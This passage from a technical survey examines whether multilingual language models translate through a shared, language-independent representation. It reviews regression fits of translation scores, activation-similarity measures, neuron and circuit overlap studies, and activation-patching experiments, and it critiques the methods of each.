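| Y | 50% | 22 | 19 | – | 13 |
| Z | 40% | 19 | 16 | 13 | – |

Every score equals 10 plus 9 if W is in the pair, 6 if X is, 3 if Y is and nothing for Z. The source-plus-target formula therefore has an $R^2$ of exactly 1. So does the linear regression on exam accuracy, with 0.3 BLEU for each percentage point above 40 in either language, and the product term adds nothing. By the criteria of Brinton and colleagues this would be a perfect interlingua, although each of the 12 translators works alone. The scores come out additive because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

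$$\log(\text{size}_S \times \text{size}_T) = \log \text{size}_S + \log \text{size}_T$$

Real translators behave in a similar way. Koehn, Birch and Steinberger (2009), in *462 Machine Translation Systems for Europe*, trained one system for every ordered pair of 22 European Union languages, mostly on legal texts. Koehn (2005), in *Europarl*, had done the same for 11 languages with the proceedings of the European Parliament. These were statistical systems of the time, each with its own table of phrase translations learned from parallel text, and they had no common representation of content. Neither work fits the source-plus-target formula, but both print all their BLEU scores, so it is possible to fit it to them by least squares. The last two rows give the results:

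| Translators | $R^2$ of source plus target | Variance between targets divided by variance between sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.932 | 9.3 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.879 | 3.9 |
| 462 separate systems | about 0.86 | about 6.3 |
| 110 separate systems | about 0.85 | about 4.8 |

Aya's translations are hardly more additive than those of systems that could not have used an interlingua. Llama's are somewhat more additive, but $R^2$ also depends on the choice of languages. Adding one language that a model handles very badly raises $R^2$ even if the errors for all the other pairs stay the same, because it adds variance that the formula easily explains. A fair comparison would use the same languages and test sentences and compare the remainders in BLEU points.

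The target language also matters more than the source in other translation systems. Koehn found German and English about equally hard to translate from, with average BLEU scores of 22.2 and 23.8, but German was much harder to translate into, at 17.7 against 27.4 for English. He attributed much of this gap to word endings, which a system has to get right when it writes German. BLEU gives no credit for a correct word with the wrong ending. Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, argue that BLEU therefore cannot show which translation directions are hard. They propose measuring how much better a system predicts the target text when it has the source than when it doesn't, which removes the difficulty of writing the target language itself. This measure is easy to compute for a language model, and it would be a better score to predict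 than BLEU.

### Testing the remainder

In the 462 systems, Spanish to Portuguese and Portuguese to Spanish both score about 10 BLEU points above the source-plus-target formula's prediction. Among Koehn's 110 systems, translation between Danish and Swedish exceeds the prediction by about 6 points in each direction. When Koehn grouped the 11 languages by how well they translated into one another, the groups roughly matched the Romance and Germanic families. So a formula can explain 85% of the variance and still leave an obvious pattern in the rest. Mechanisms specific to a language pair would show up in that pattern.

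A stronger test adds terms for it:

$$t_{ST} = \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T + \gamma_R\, R_{ST} + \gamma_P \log P_{ST}$$

$R_{ST}$ is the relatedness of the two languages, and $P_{ST}$ is the amount of parallel text for the pair in the training data. The terms have to be fitted together, because related languages are often spoken in neighbouring countries and so have more parallel text.

The coefficient $\gamma_P$ bears more directly on account D than the other coefficient does. Suppose that Y and Z in the invented example have 8 units of parallel text instead of 2. With separate translators, the pair's score rises from 13 to 19 and no other score changes. In a model with an interlingua, the extra text should improve reading and writing in both languages, so their scores with W and X should rise too. This test works only if some pairs have more or less parallel text than the sizes of the languages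 suggest. In the original version of the example, $\log P_{ST}$ is exactly a sum of two language effects, so no regression could separate it from them. An experimenter would need pairs like Maltese and English, which are both official languages of Malta. The test also needs many languages. With four, the source and target terms absorb two thirds of the extra 6 points, while with 24 they would absorb only about 9%.

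A positive $\gamma_R$ is harder to interpret. It might reflect mappings specific to related pairs, or a model that uses an interlingua for most of the content but carries over some of the source's wording, which does little harm between Spanish and Portuguese but a lot between Spanish and Turkish. In either case, the output would depend on something other than language-agnostic content.

Brinton and colleagues did not relate their remainder to either quantity, and the closest existing work, on relatedness, does not settle the question. Koehn and colleagues ran such regressions on raw BLEU scores. Taken separately, differences in word order explained 26.7% of the variance, relatedness 11.5%, and the number of training sentences 3.4%. These figures give a baseline for systems built separately for each language pair.

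*Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) reports that many language models do worse when the two languages differ more in syntax, and that Chinese–French scores lower than French–Italian. But Chinese is grammatically far from most languages in such comparisons, so a correlation with raw scores may only show that the models translate Chinese poorly. In *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 translate English sentences into 88 languages and back, and had Llama 2 do the same with 26. Scores fell with distance from English and rose with training data, and distance mattered less where data were plentiful. Since every pair included English, distance from English is a property of the other language, and $\alpha_S$ and $\beta_T$ would absorb it. Round-trip scores can also mislead. In Koehn's systems, English to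 Greek and back scored higher than English to Portuguese and back, although the Greek systems did worse in each direction separately.

The 552 pairs are not independent, because each of the 24 languages appears in 46 of them. So to judge whether $\gamma_R$ is larger than chance would produce, an experimenter can shuffle the languages' names in the table of relatedness a few thousand times and refit the model each time. The experimenter should also check how much of the remainder is noise by splitting the test sentences into two halves and computing each pair's remainder on both. If pairs that beat the prediction on one half don't tend to beat it on the other, there is no stable pair effect to attribute to special machinery.

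## Comparing activations, features and circuits across languages and tasks

Besides using translation scores and exam results, researchers record activations inside the model and compare them directly to find out whether two languages or two tasks share a representation. Accounts A, B and C all predict similar activations when the same meaning appears in two languages, and only a comparison across tasks could separate A from C. The same two sets of activations can score 1 on one measure of similarity and 0 on another.

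### Retrieving translations

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

An experimenter runs the model on a few hundred English sentences and their French translations and keeps one vector per sentence from a chosen layer. For each English vector, the experimenter finds the French vector with the highest cosine similarity. The score is the share of English sentences matched to their own translations.

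Some invented vectors show how little a perfect score can mean:

| Sentence | English vector | French vector |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is too hot | (10, 2, 0) | (10, 1, 5) |
| The train is late | (10, −2, 0) | (10, −1, 5) |

The English soup sentence has a cosine of 0.89 with its translation and 0.86 with the French train sentence, so retrieval succeeds. But it has a cosine of 0.92 with the English train sentence, so changing the language moves the vector further than changing the meaning does. Perfect retrieval shows that the activations encode enough of the meaning, in a compatible way, to tell these sentences apart, but they could still depend heavily on the language. A high average cosine also needs a baseline from unrelated sentences. Here even unrelated sentences have a cosine of 0.86, because every sentence's vector has the same large first number.

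Names and numbers can also make retrieval succeed, because they often look the same in both languages. A harder test includes candidates that share the same names and numbers but differ in meaning, such as "Anna sold Marco 12 tickets" and "Marco sold Anna 12 tickets".

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in the other. Put the English vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the French vectors, in the same order, in the rows of $Y$, and subtract each column's average. The linear version is

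$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose the English vectors for soup and train are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the French ones are (0, 1) and (0, −1). CKA is 1, although each English vector has a cosine of 0 with its French counterpart. A later component that uses only the first number could distinguish soup from train in English but not in French, where that number is always 0. So a high CKA shows that two languages arrange meanings in a similar pattern, but the same component may still not work on both.

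CKA also tends to be high when there are few sentences. For two sets of independent random vectors with $p$ numbers per vector, CKA over $n$ sentences is roughly $p/(p+n)$, which is 0.98 for 60 sentences and 3,072 numbers per vector. Real activations vary along fewer directions, which weakens the effect, but an experimenter should still recompute CKA after shuffling the sentences of one language.

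### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses prompts that differ in several known ways and tests which difference best explains the similarities. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, applied it to attention heads. They recorded each head's output on every prompt and computed the cosine for every pair of prompts. They then made a second table, with a 1 for each pair that shared a relation, such as "opposite of", and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two tables:

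$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \rho\big(\cos(h_i, h_j),\; \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{relation}_i = \mathrm{relation}_j]\big), \quad i<j$$

For example, an antonym prompt and a translation prompt, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version, make six pairs. In two of these pairs, both prompts share a relation. If those two pairs have the highest cosines, the score is 0.83, the maximum when all six cosines differ. Rank correlation ignores the size of the gap, so the score is the same whether their cosines are far above the others or only slightly above. A high score therefore shows that pairs with the same relation tend to have higher cosines, but later layers might be unable to use a small difference, or might not use it.

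RSA suits the question of translation because an experimenter can make separate tables for meaning, language and task. In a decoder-only model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the instruction to translate or paraphrase comes after the sentence, the activations on the sentence are therefore identical in both prompts, and every measure in this section would reach its maximum whichever account is true. To avoid this, the experimenter has to put the instruction first or compare activations at positions after it.

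### Overlap

Researchers can also list which units are active for each language and count the units in common. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Some papers measure the overlap between two sets of features with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. Others divide the number of shared features by the size of one set. Two sets of 128 features with 64 in common have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 and a shared fraction of 0.5, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Two random sets of 128 from a dictionary of 8,192 features would have about two in common.

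This random baseline is usually too low, because a feature that is active on almost every input will be common to any two languages, whatever the sentences mean. A better baseline is the overlap between sentences with different meanings. Overlap also ignores how active a feature is, so a feature with a value of 0.1 in English and 10 in French counts as shared.

The same formula works for a circuit's edges, the connections through which one component affects another. Comparing edges is a stricter test because two circuits can share all their components but none of their edges, as when English uses a→b and b→c while French uses a→c and c→b.

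### Neurons in three tasks

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across ten languages in three tasks, mainly in the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B. In the first task, the model judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In the second, it named the capital of a country. In the third, it read an English passage containing an altered fact and answered a question about it in one of the ten languages.

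For each example they recorded which neurons in the feed-forward blocks had an activation above zero at the last token of the prompt. If $A_{i,p}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in language $p$, the set of all-shared neurons is

$$N_{\text{all}} = \bigcap_{p=1}^{10} \{\, i : A_{i,p} > 0 \,\}.$$

The other neurons were active in some of the languages, in exactly one, or in none. Naming capitals involved more neurons that were active in only one or some of the languages, while the other two tasks involved many more that were active in all of them. Related languages did not consistently share more neurons. For example, when the model named capitals, German overlapped with Chinese in the upper layers about as much as with French.

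Almost no neuron kept the same classification across all examples of a task. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that a neuron's role depends on the meaning of the input, but the criterion is very strict. A neuron that is active on a random 99% of inputs would be active in all ten languages, and so classified as all-shared, in about 90% of examples. It would almost certainly not be all-shared in at least one of the 348 examples about capitals.

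They then set each group of neurons to zero and measured accuracy (in per cent):

| Neurons set to zero | Inference, English | Inference, German | Questions, English | Questions, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 41.8 | 96.2 | 30.6 |
| Active in all ten languages (9–10% of neurons) | 16.7 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| Active in some languages (10–13%) | 52.9 | 40.4 | 90.2 | 25.4 |
| Random 15% | 53.1 | 41.8 | 94.8 | 0.8 |

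The all-shared neurons clearly matter, but these results don't show that they carry meaning. The inference task has three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. An accuracy of 3.5% suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers. All-shared neurons made the largest contributions to the output on average, so a random set of the same size is a weak control. In Russian, removing random neurons harmed question answering slightly more than removing the all-shared ones did.

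The more serious limitation for the interlingua hypothesis is that Wang and colleagues compared the proportions of each type of neuron across tasks, and two tasks could have identical proportions without sharing any neurons. Their tasks also did not include translation.

### Circuits for antonyms, categories and translation

A list of active neurons also leaves out how they affect one another. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for whole circuits. A cross-layer transcoder is a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks from a small number of active features. Each feature is computed from the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the reproduced outputs at that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects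 the others and the predicted token, and keep the most influential features as a circuit.

They trained small GPT-2-style models, with 12 layers and 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and one further model had no English at all. For each feature they calculated the share $p_l$ of its active sequences that were in language $l$, and from these shares a normalised entropy:

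$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature divided equally between French and German scores 0.43. In every mixture, average entropy was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English had the same pattern, so English isn't necessary for multilingual features to develop. The pattern did not appear in models with four layers.

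The single-language prompts included 'The opposite of "men" is "' and "Football, cycling, baseball are all". The middle of each circuit consisted largely of multilingual features. When the model trained on 90% English failed the antonym prompt in Arabic, a cluster of features for men and women was missing, and adding it produced the right answer. Harrasse and colleagues chose the strength of such interventions by trying multipliers up to 30 for the answer cluster and down to −30 for features that copied the word "men". The result confirms which answer the cluster promotes, but an intervention that strong is only weak evidence about what the model does without it.

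They also ran translation prompts on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, such as "English: Flower, Français:" and the Arabic equivalent, and prompts such as "The best dish is", where the expected food differs by language. The circuits for these prompts had the same three phases as the others, with language-specific features at both ends and multilingual features in the middle.

Account A predicts this, but so does C, because a translation mechanism that serves every language pair would also contain multilingual features. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would have to count how many features the circuit for translating *flower* shares with the circuit for antonyms in the same model. Harrasse and colleagues compared the pattern across layers instead. Their method holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain how attention heads select what to translate. They also grouped the features into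 clusters by hand, although the entropy of each layer doesn't depend on that grouping.

One of their overlap figures is hard to interpret. They report that 77 to 84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English. But they define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could qualify for two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so the definition can't produce such high overlaps.

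### Agreement in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* compares circuits across many more languages but for only one task. The prompts have the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", translated into each language. The researchers patched one attention head at a time from a prompt with one subject, such as *she*, into a prompt with another, such as *I*. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the ending that fits the first subject minus its score for the ending that fits the second. The recovery is

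$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where "clean" means the unpatched *she* prompt and "corrupted" the unpatched *I* prompt. If $\Delta$ is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after patching, the head recovers a quarter of the difference. Each language thus gets a table with one number per head, and the researchers correlated these tables between languages within the same model.

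The correlations were strongly positive among the 24 languages with agreement endings. They were weaker on a broader measure that counted any increase in the right verb form's score, even if the form didn't change with the subject. On that measure, languages without such endings resembled the others much less. The English table was more like those of the languages with endings when the phrase was *she walks*, which needs an ending, than when it was *I walk*, which doesn't.

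The researchers correlated absolute values, so an attention head that promotes the correct ending in Spanish and suppresses it in Polish counts as a match. They also kept only prompts that the model completed correctly and, in the languages with endings, only verbs whose forms differed in the last token. Even a perfect result would not distinguish the four accounts, because all of them allow for the model using the same mechanisms to write a given language in every task.

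### Heads that represent a task and heads that drive it

Opiełka and colleagues used RSA to test whether a representation that stays the same across prompts also determines the output. They used seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice), with 50 prompts for each pairing of relation and format. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

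They built two kinds of vector, each by summing the outputs of selected attention heads. For a function vector, which can make a model perform a task, they patched heads' average outputs from correct prompts into prompts with scrambled examples and chose the heads that most raised the probability of the right answer. For a concept vector, they chose the heads with the highest RSA scores for the relation.

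Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (cosine close to 0) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors, so concept vectors depended less on format, but still depended on it. The two methods' top ten heads had at most one in common in any model. The separation isn't complete, because the top 100 heads in the smaller Llama model had 28 in common, while random lists would share about 10.

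The concept vectors would group prompts by relation to some extent simply because Opiełka and colleagues had chosen their heads for doing so. A better test is what happens when they are added to the model's activations. In one prompt for the larger Llama model, antonym examples preceded examples of English-to-French translation, and the last word was *salty*. The model favoured a French translation. The table shows which token gained most when the researchers added an antonym vector taken from each format:

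| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | *sweet*, +56 points | *sweet*, +49 points |
| French, open-ended | first token of a French word, +31 | *sweet*, +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | *sweet*, +35 |

Adding concept vectors from English antonym prompts to Spanish prompts moved the model towards the Spanish antonym. These vectors therefore seem to carry "give the opposite" separately from "write English", as account A requires of a task signal. But they could only strengthen a task that the prompt already contained, and had little effect on prompts without examples. Patching also did not identify the heads they came from as causes of the right answer.

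The invariant representation here is of the relation, which is part of the task signal. The results show that an experimenter who finds a stable representation can't assume that the model's answers depend on it, but they don't establish whether the content of a sentence differs between formats.

Low similarity can also be misleading. Patching heads from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones still raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 points, and three of the five most effective heads were among those that make up the function vectors. Two nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a small component, which later layers may use. So even if the activations for two language pairs differed as much as account D predicts, that would not prove that the pairs use separate mappings.

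All seven relations involve single words or short phrases. Opiełka and colleagues also chose one set of concept heads for all the relations, so they may have missed heads that represent only translation.

### Similar features that cannot be exchanged

Bogdanov and Huang tested whether similarity between languages predicts that features can be exchanged. They gave five models school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages (60 to 202). At each of 78 layers across the five models, they trained two sparse autoencoders, each describing an activation with at most 128 active features. One autoencoder learned only to reconstruct the activations. The other, the geometry-invariant version, also learned to give similar features to the same problem in different languages.

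They then took two solutions to the same problem, found the set $S$ of features active in both, and replaced those features' values in one language with the values from the other. They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes, and divided by the number of features swapped:

$$\text{disruption per feature} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cross}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{same}}}{|S|}$$

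$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{same}}$ is the value for swaps within one language. If similarity guaranteed exchangeability, the autoencoder with the higher CKA should also have the less disruptive swaps. The last two columns compare the geometry-invariant autoencoder with the ordinary one:

| Model | Features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Average change in CKA | Layers with less disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
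| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | +0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | +0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | +0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | +0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | +0.24 | 7 of 20 |

CKA rose at nearly every layer, but disruption fell at only 39 of the 78 layers. Disruption got worse at most layers in Llama, even though Llama had the largest rise in CKA. Both autoencoders describe the same unchanged model, so these rises in CKA come from the autoencoder's training. Reported similarity between features in two languages may therefore partly reflect how researchers trained the autoencoder.

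The Gemma results show that overlap is easy to overinterpret. About 90% of Gemma's active features were the same in two languages. Yet at the one Gemma layer where Bogdanov and Huang ran this control with the ordinary autoencoder, values from a different problem did no more damage than values from the same problem in another language (0.0081 and 0.0088 per feature), so most of the overlap there can't have been about the particular problem. Across all models and both autoencoders, values from a different problem did more damage in 12 of 14 comparisons. Bogdanov and Huang also examined the most consistently shared features in four of the models and found that they responded to things like the full stop at the end of an answer, or the verb before it (*is*, *ist*, *es*).

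Comparisons between models are less reliable. A swap in Gemma replaced over 100 values, while one in Llama replaced about seven, and dividing by the number of features corrects for this only if the features' effects are additive. The scale of the activations also mattered. When Bogdanov and Huang repeated the swaps on normalised activations, the conclusion changed at three of the four Llama and Phi layers they checked, but at neither of the two Qwen layers. No model had more than 4 billion parameters. The original and replacement values in every swap both came from solving mathematics problems, so the experiment did not test whether features can be exchanged between tasks.

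## Swapping activations between prompts

Bogdanov and Huang found that two activations can be similar without being interchangeable, so activation patching is a more direct test. Here, the donor is the prompt that supplies the activation, the recipient is the prompt that receives it, and a state is the residual stream at one token position after a given layer.

### The output language arrives before the word

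Dumas and colleagues used prompts that translate single words, with five examples before the word in question. The last two lines might be:

```
English: "spoon" - Français: "cuillère"
English: "lemon" - Français: "
```

In their first experiment, on Llama 2 7B, the donor translated a word such as *book* from German to Italian, and the recipient translated a word such as *lemon* from French to Chinese. They copied the state at the final quotation mark, where the model predicts the translation, from the donor to the recipient at a single layer. They did this at each of the model's 32 layers for 200 pairs of prompts:

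| Layer of the swap (0–31) | Output that the model favoured | What the donor's state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | *lemon* in Chinese | Neither language nor word |
| 12 to about 16 | *lemon* in Italian | The output language |
| About 16 onwards | *book* in Italian | Both |

The middle row shows that at layer 12 the donor's state already contains the signal to write Italian, but doesn't yet contain *book*. Later layers therefore take *lemon* from the recipient's own text and write it in Italian. Before layer 12, the state seems only to mark that an answer comes next. Replacing it with a state from a prompt with the same layout but random words in random languages did no harm.

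The middle stage was shorter or weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2025) found that the word came before the language when models recalled facts.

These results fit both of Dumas and colleagues' hypotheses, that the model represents concepts separately from languages (H1) and that it entangles the two (H2). They next copied the states at the last token of the German word itself into the corresponding position in the French-to-Chinese prompt, from a chosen layer through the last. The model then wrote the Chinese word for *book*, as long as the copying began at layer 15 or earlier.

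Accounts A, B and C predict new content in the recipient's language. Account D predicts a breakdown only if the model keeps applying its French-to-Chinese mapping. If the inserted states also mark their content as German, the model could switch to a German-to-Chinese mapping and still get the right answer.

### Averaging a concept over languages

To prevent such a switch, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states of one concept over five donors. The donors translated from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If each state is the sum of a concept part $c$ and a language part $l_i$, the average is

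$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(c + l_i) = c + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} l_i.$$

If the concept has a separate representation $c$, averaging preserves it and mixes the language parts. Under H2 there is no separate $c$, and the average mixes five language-specific vectors that no single mapping can handle. Dumas and colleagues found that the average made the right Chinese word more probable than a single donor did, including in the other models they tried, such as Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over five donors for the same language pair brought no such gain. They suggest that the average works like a majority vote, because a model may misread a word in one language but seldom in all five.

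This supports H1, but some of the gain may come from a leak. One of the five donors translated from Chinese, so its prompt contained the word that the recipient had to produce. The leak can't explain the transfer itself, because the swap also worked with a single German-to-Italian donor, whose prompt didn't contain that word.

A model with separate mappings might also translate correctly from an averaged vector. Suppose each mapping into Chinese responds only to its own source language's part of the vector. Each would receive a fifth of its usual input, but all five would favour the same Chinese word, so together they could still produce it. A model would need a great many mappings for this to work, so H1 is the simpler explanation, but the experiment doesn't exclude the alternative. Feucht and colleagues found similar independence from language when they swapped only the outputs of concept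 induction heads.

### When the shared representation appears in training

A model might start training with separate representations for each language and merge them later. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Meanings Meet* by repeating the averaging experiment on 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages, saved at different points in its training. They used 256 pairs of nouns and counted a swap as successful only if the model wrote the whole expected word, because the common method of scoring only the first token doesn't distinguish *organ* from *organizer*.

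Their donors excluded English and both of the recipient's languages, which removes the leak. For a French-to-English recipient, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. But when the output was Chinese, the donors still included Cantonese, which shares many written nouns with Mandarin.

Throughout training, for most language pairs, the model translated the inserted concept about as accurately as the same word without a swap, or more accurately. If the representations had started out separate, the model should have gone through a period when it could translate but the swaps failed. The earliest version tested had already trained on about 48 billion of the 4 trillion tokens, so a brief period like this could have ended before then.

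Native speakers then checked the outputs by hand. Some of the gains from averaging came from choosing a different sense of a word or from not copying the source word, and don't show better translation. For example, French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". In ordinary translation, the model chose *avocado* where the word list expected *attorney*. The swap corrected this because words for "lawyer" in the other languages don't share the ambiguity. The model also tended to copy French *tour* into English unchanged, whereas the swap produced *tower*.

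Many of the wrong answers were close in meaning to the correct word, such as *dress* for *skirt* or *drink* for *liquor*, so the inserted state evidently contained part of the meaning. Rare words failed more often than common ones.

In the last tenth of training, the developers added parallel texts that didn't go through English. Exact matches then increased while the share of synonyms stayed about the same. Körner and colleagues attribute this to the parallel texts, but the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% at the same point, so either change could be responsible.

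### Whether models translate through English

One early result suggested that the shared representation might simply be English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens, which takes vectors from a model's earlier layers and converts them into token probabilities as the model's last step would. As Dumas and colleagues summarise the result, the middle layers gave English words in simple multilingual tasks, even when neither the input nor the output was English, and the last layers then gave words in the output language.

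Finding English words in Llama 2's middle layers with the logit lens doesn't show whether the model translates French into Chinese through English or through a representation that belongs to no language. If it translates through English, its intermediate representation is tied to a language, and the interlingua hypothesis is false as stated. But the logit lens can only show which tokens a vector is closest to, and in a model trained mostly on English, even a representation of lemons that belonged to no language would probably be closest to *lemon*.

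Swaps are more informative. If the model translated through English words, English donors should supply the clearest input. Körner and colleagues tested this using donor prompts that copied an English word. These did best at first when the output was also English, but for Chinese and Russian output they did no better than an average of donors in other languages, and sometimes worse. The comparison slightly disadvantages English, because averaging over dozens of donors removes noise that remains in a single English prompt. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on an English dataset, English donors generally did better. How much a model favours English therefore seems to depend on its training data.

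Grammatical gender is another clue, because English nouns don't have it. A model couldn't get the masculine gender of the German *Tisch* from the English word "table". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found one sparse autoencoder feature in Llama-3-8B that was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages they tested that mark it. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the common medium may be concepts rather than English words, although they expect the concepts to lean towards English.

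*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports directions that are associated with English words and affect Chinese output. It estimates how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ affects the model's final vectors at the same and later positions, and averages this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that converts final vectors into token scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for *big* makes the model, on average, more likely to write *big* now or later.

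To exchange two concepts $s$ and $t$, they put the two directions in the columns of a matrix $V$, and computed how much of each the vector $h$ contains:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\tilde{c} - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\tilde{c}$ is $c$ with its two numbers swapped. For example, if $c$ is (5, 1), then $\tilde{c}$ is (1, 5). Everything outside the two directions in $V$ stays the same.

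Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Chinese prompt that called for the opposite of "small", and found that the directions for English *big* and *bigger* were active in the middle layers. Swapping these with the directions for *long* and *longer* changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". Directions named after English words therefore helped to produce Chinese output. This doesn't show that the directions represent English words specifically, because a language-neutral representation of size would also make the model more likely to write *big* in English contexts.

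A more precise test would use two meanings that English covers with one word. German *wissen* and *kennen* both translate as *know*, but Spanish makes much the same distinction with *saber* and *conocer*. An experimenter could take the state for either German word from a German-to-Italian prompt and insert it into a French-to-Spanish one. If the model reliably wrote *conocer* for *kennen* and *saber* for *wissen*, the inserted state must have included more than the English word.

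### From translation prompts to definitions

Swaps between two translation prompts test only whether the content is independent of language, because the model performs the same task in the donor and the recipient. Dumas and colleagues also moved states from translation prompts into prompts that ask the model to define a word. A definition prompt contains example definitions such as `"apple": "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin"` and ends with the word to define. They replaced the states at the last token of that word, at every layer, with an average over donor prompts in several languages, using translation prompts as donors in one version and definition prompts in the other.

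They used a separate language model to measure how similar each generated definition was to reference definitions of the donor's word. Definitions from both sets of donors scored about the same, and they did about as well as, or better than, the definitions Llama 2 gave when asked directly. Llama 2 can therefore define a word using what it stores at that word while preparing to translate it.

But this doesn't rule out account C, because the swap takes its states from the word, and a translation mechanism may act only later, at the final quotation mark. Dumas and colleagues also replaced the states at every layer, starting with the first, where a state contains little more than the word's identity. Replacing the states at only the middle and later layers would be a stricter test, because the model could then base its definition only on what it had already worked out about the word.

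### Using grammatical features from ordinary sentences

Brinkmann and colleagues used ordinary sentences in one language to look for grammatical features that they could then use to change translations. Using annotated sentences in 23 languages, they trained a simple classifier on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B or Aya-23-8B for each language and grammatical property, such as plural number or past tense. They then estimated which 32 sparse autoencoder features most influenced each classifier. For some properties, the overlap between different languages' sets of features reached about 50%.

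Llama's classifiers depended mostly on features shared between languages. Ablating every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced their average accuracy to 61%, and ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%.

Next, they had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish, and raised or lowered a single feature at the latest token as the model wrote. For example, changing a past-tense feature could make a present-tense sentence come out in the past tense. Changing one feature was often enough to change the intended property and seldom affected others, but for some properties it often failed. The researchers also had to adjust the strength of the change for each property and language, often beyond the feature's natural range, and some outputs became nonsense.

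This is close to what Brinton and colleagues' second prediction requires, a representation that affects both translation and single-language work, but two gaps remain. In the single-language work, the features affected a classifier that the researchers had trained rather than the model's own output. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on the classifier had little effect on that output. In translation, they intervened while the model was writing, and all four accounts allow the model to use general machinery for writing.

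### One representation, several questions

If account A is right, it must be possible to change the content and the task of a translation prompt independently. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) changed the operation, the word and the language separately in antonym prompts. A researcher could connect this to translation by inserting the word's activations from an antonym prompt into a translation prompt.

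*Verbalizable Representations* tests directly whether several tasks can use the same representation. It swaps the direction for *France* with the direction for *China* in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, using the same intervention each time. If the tasks share a representation, each answer should change to the one for China, and in this example each did.

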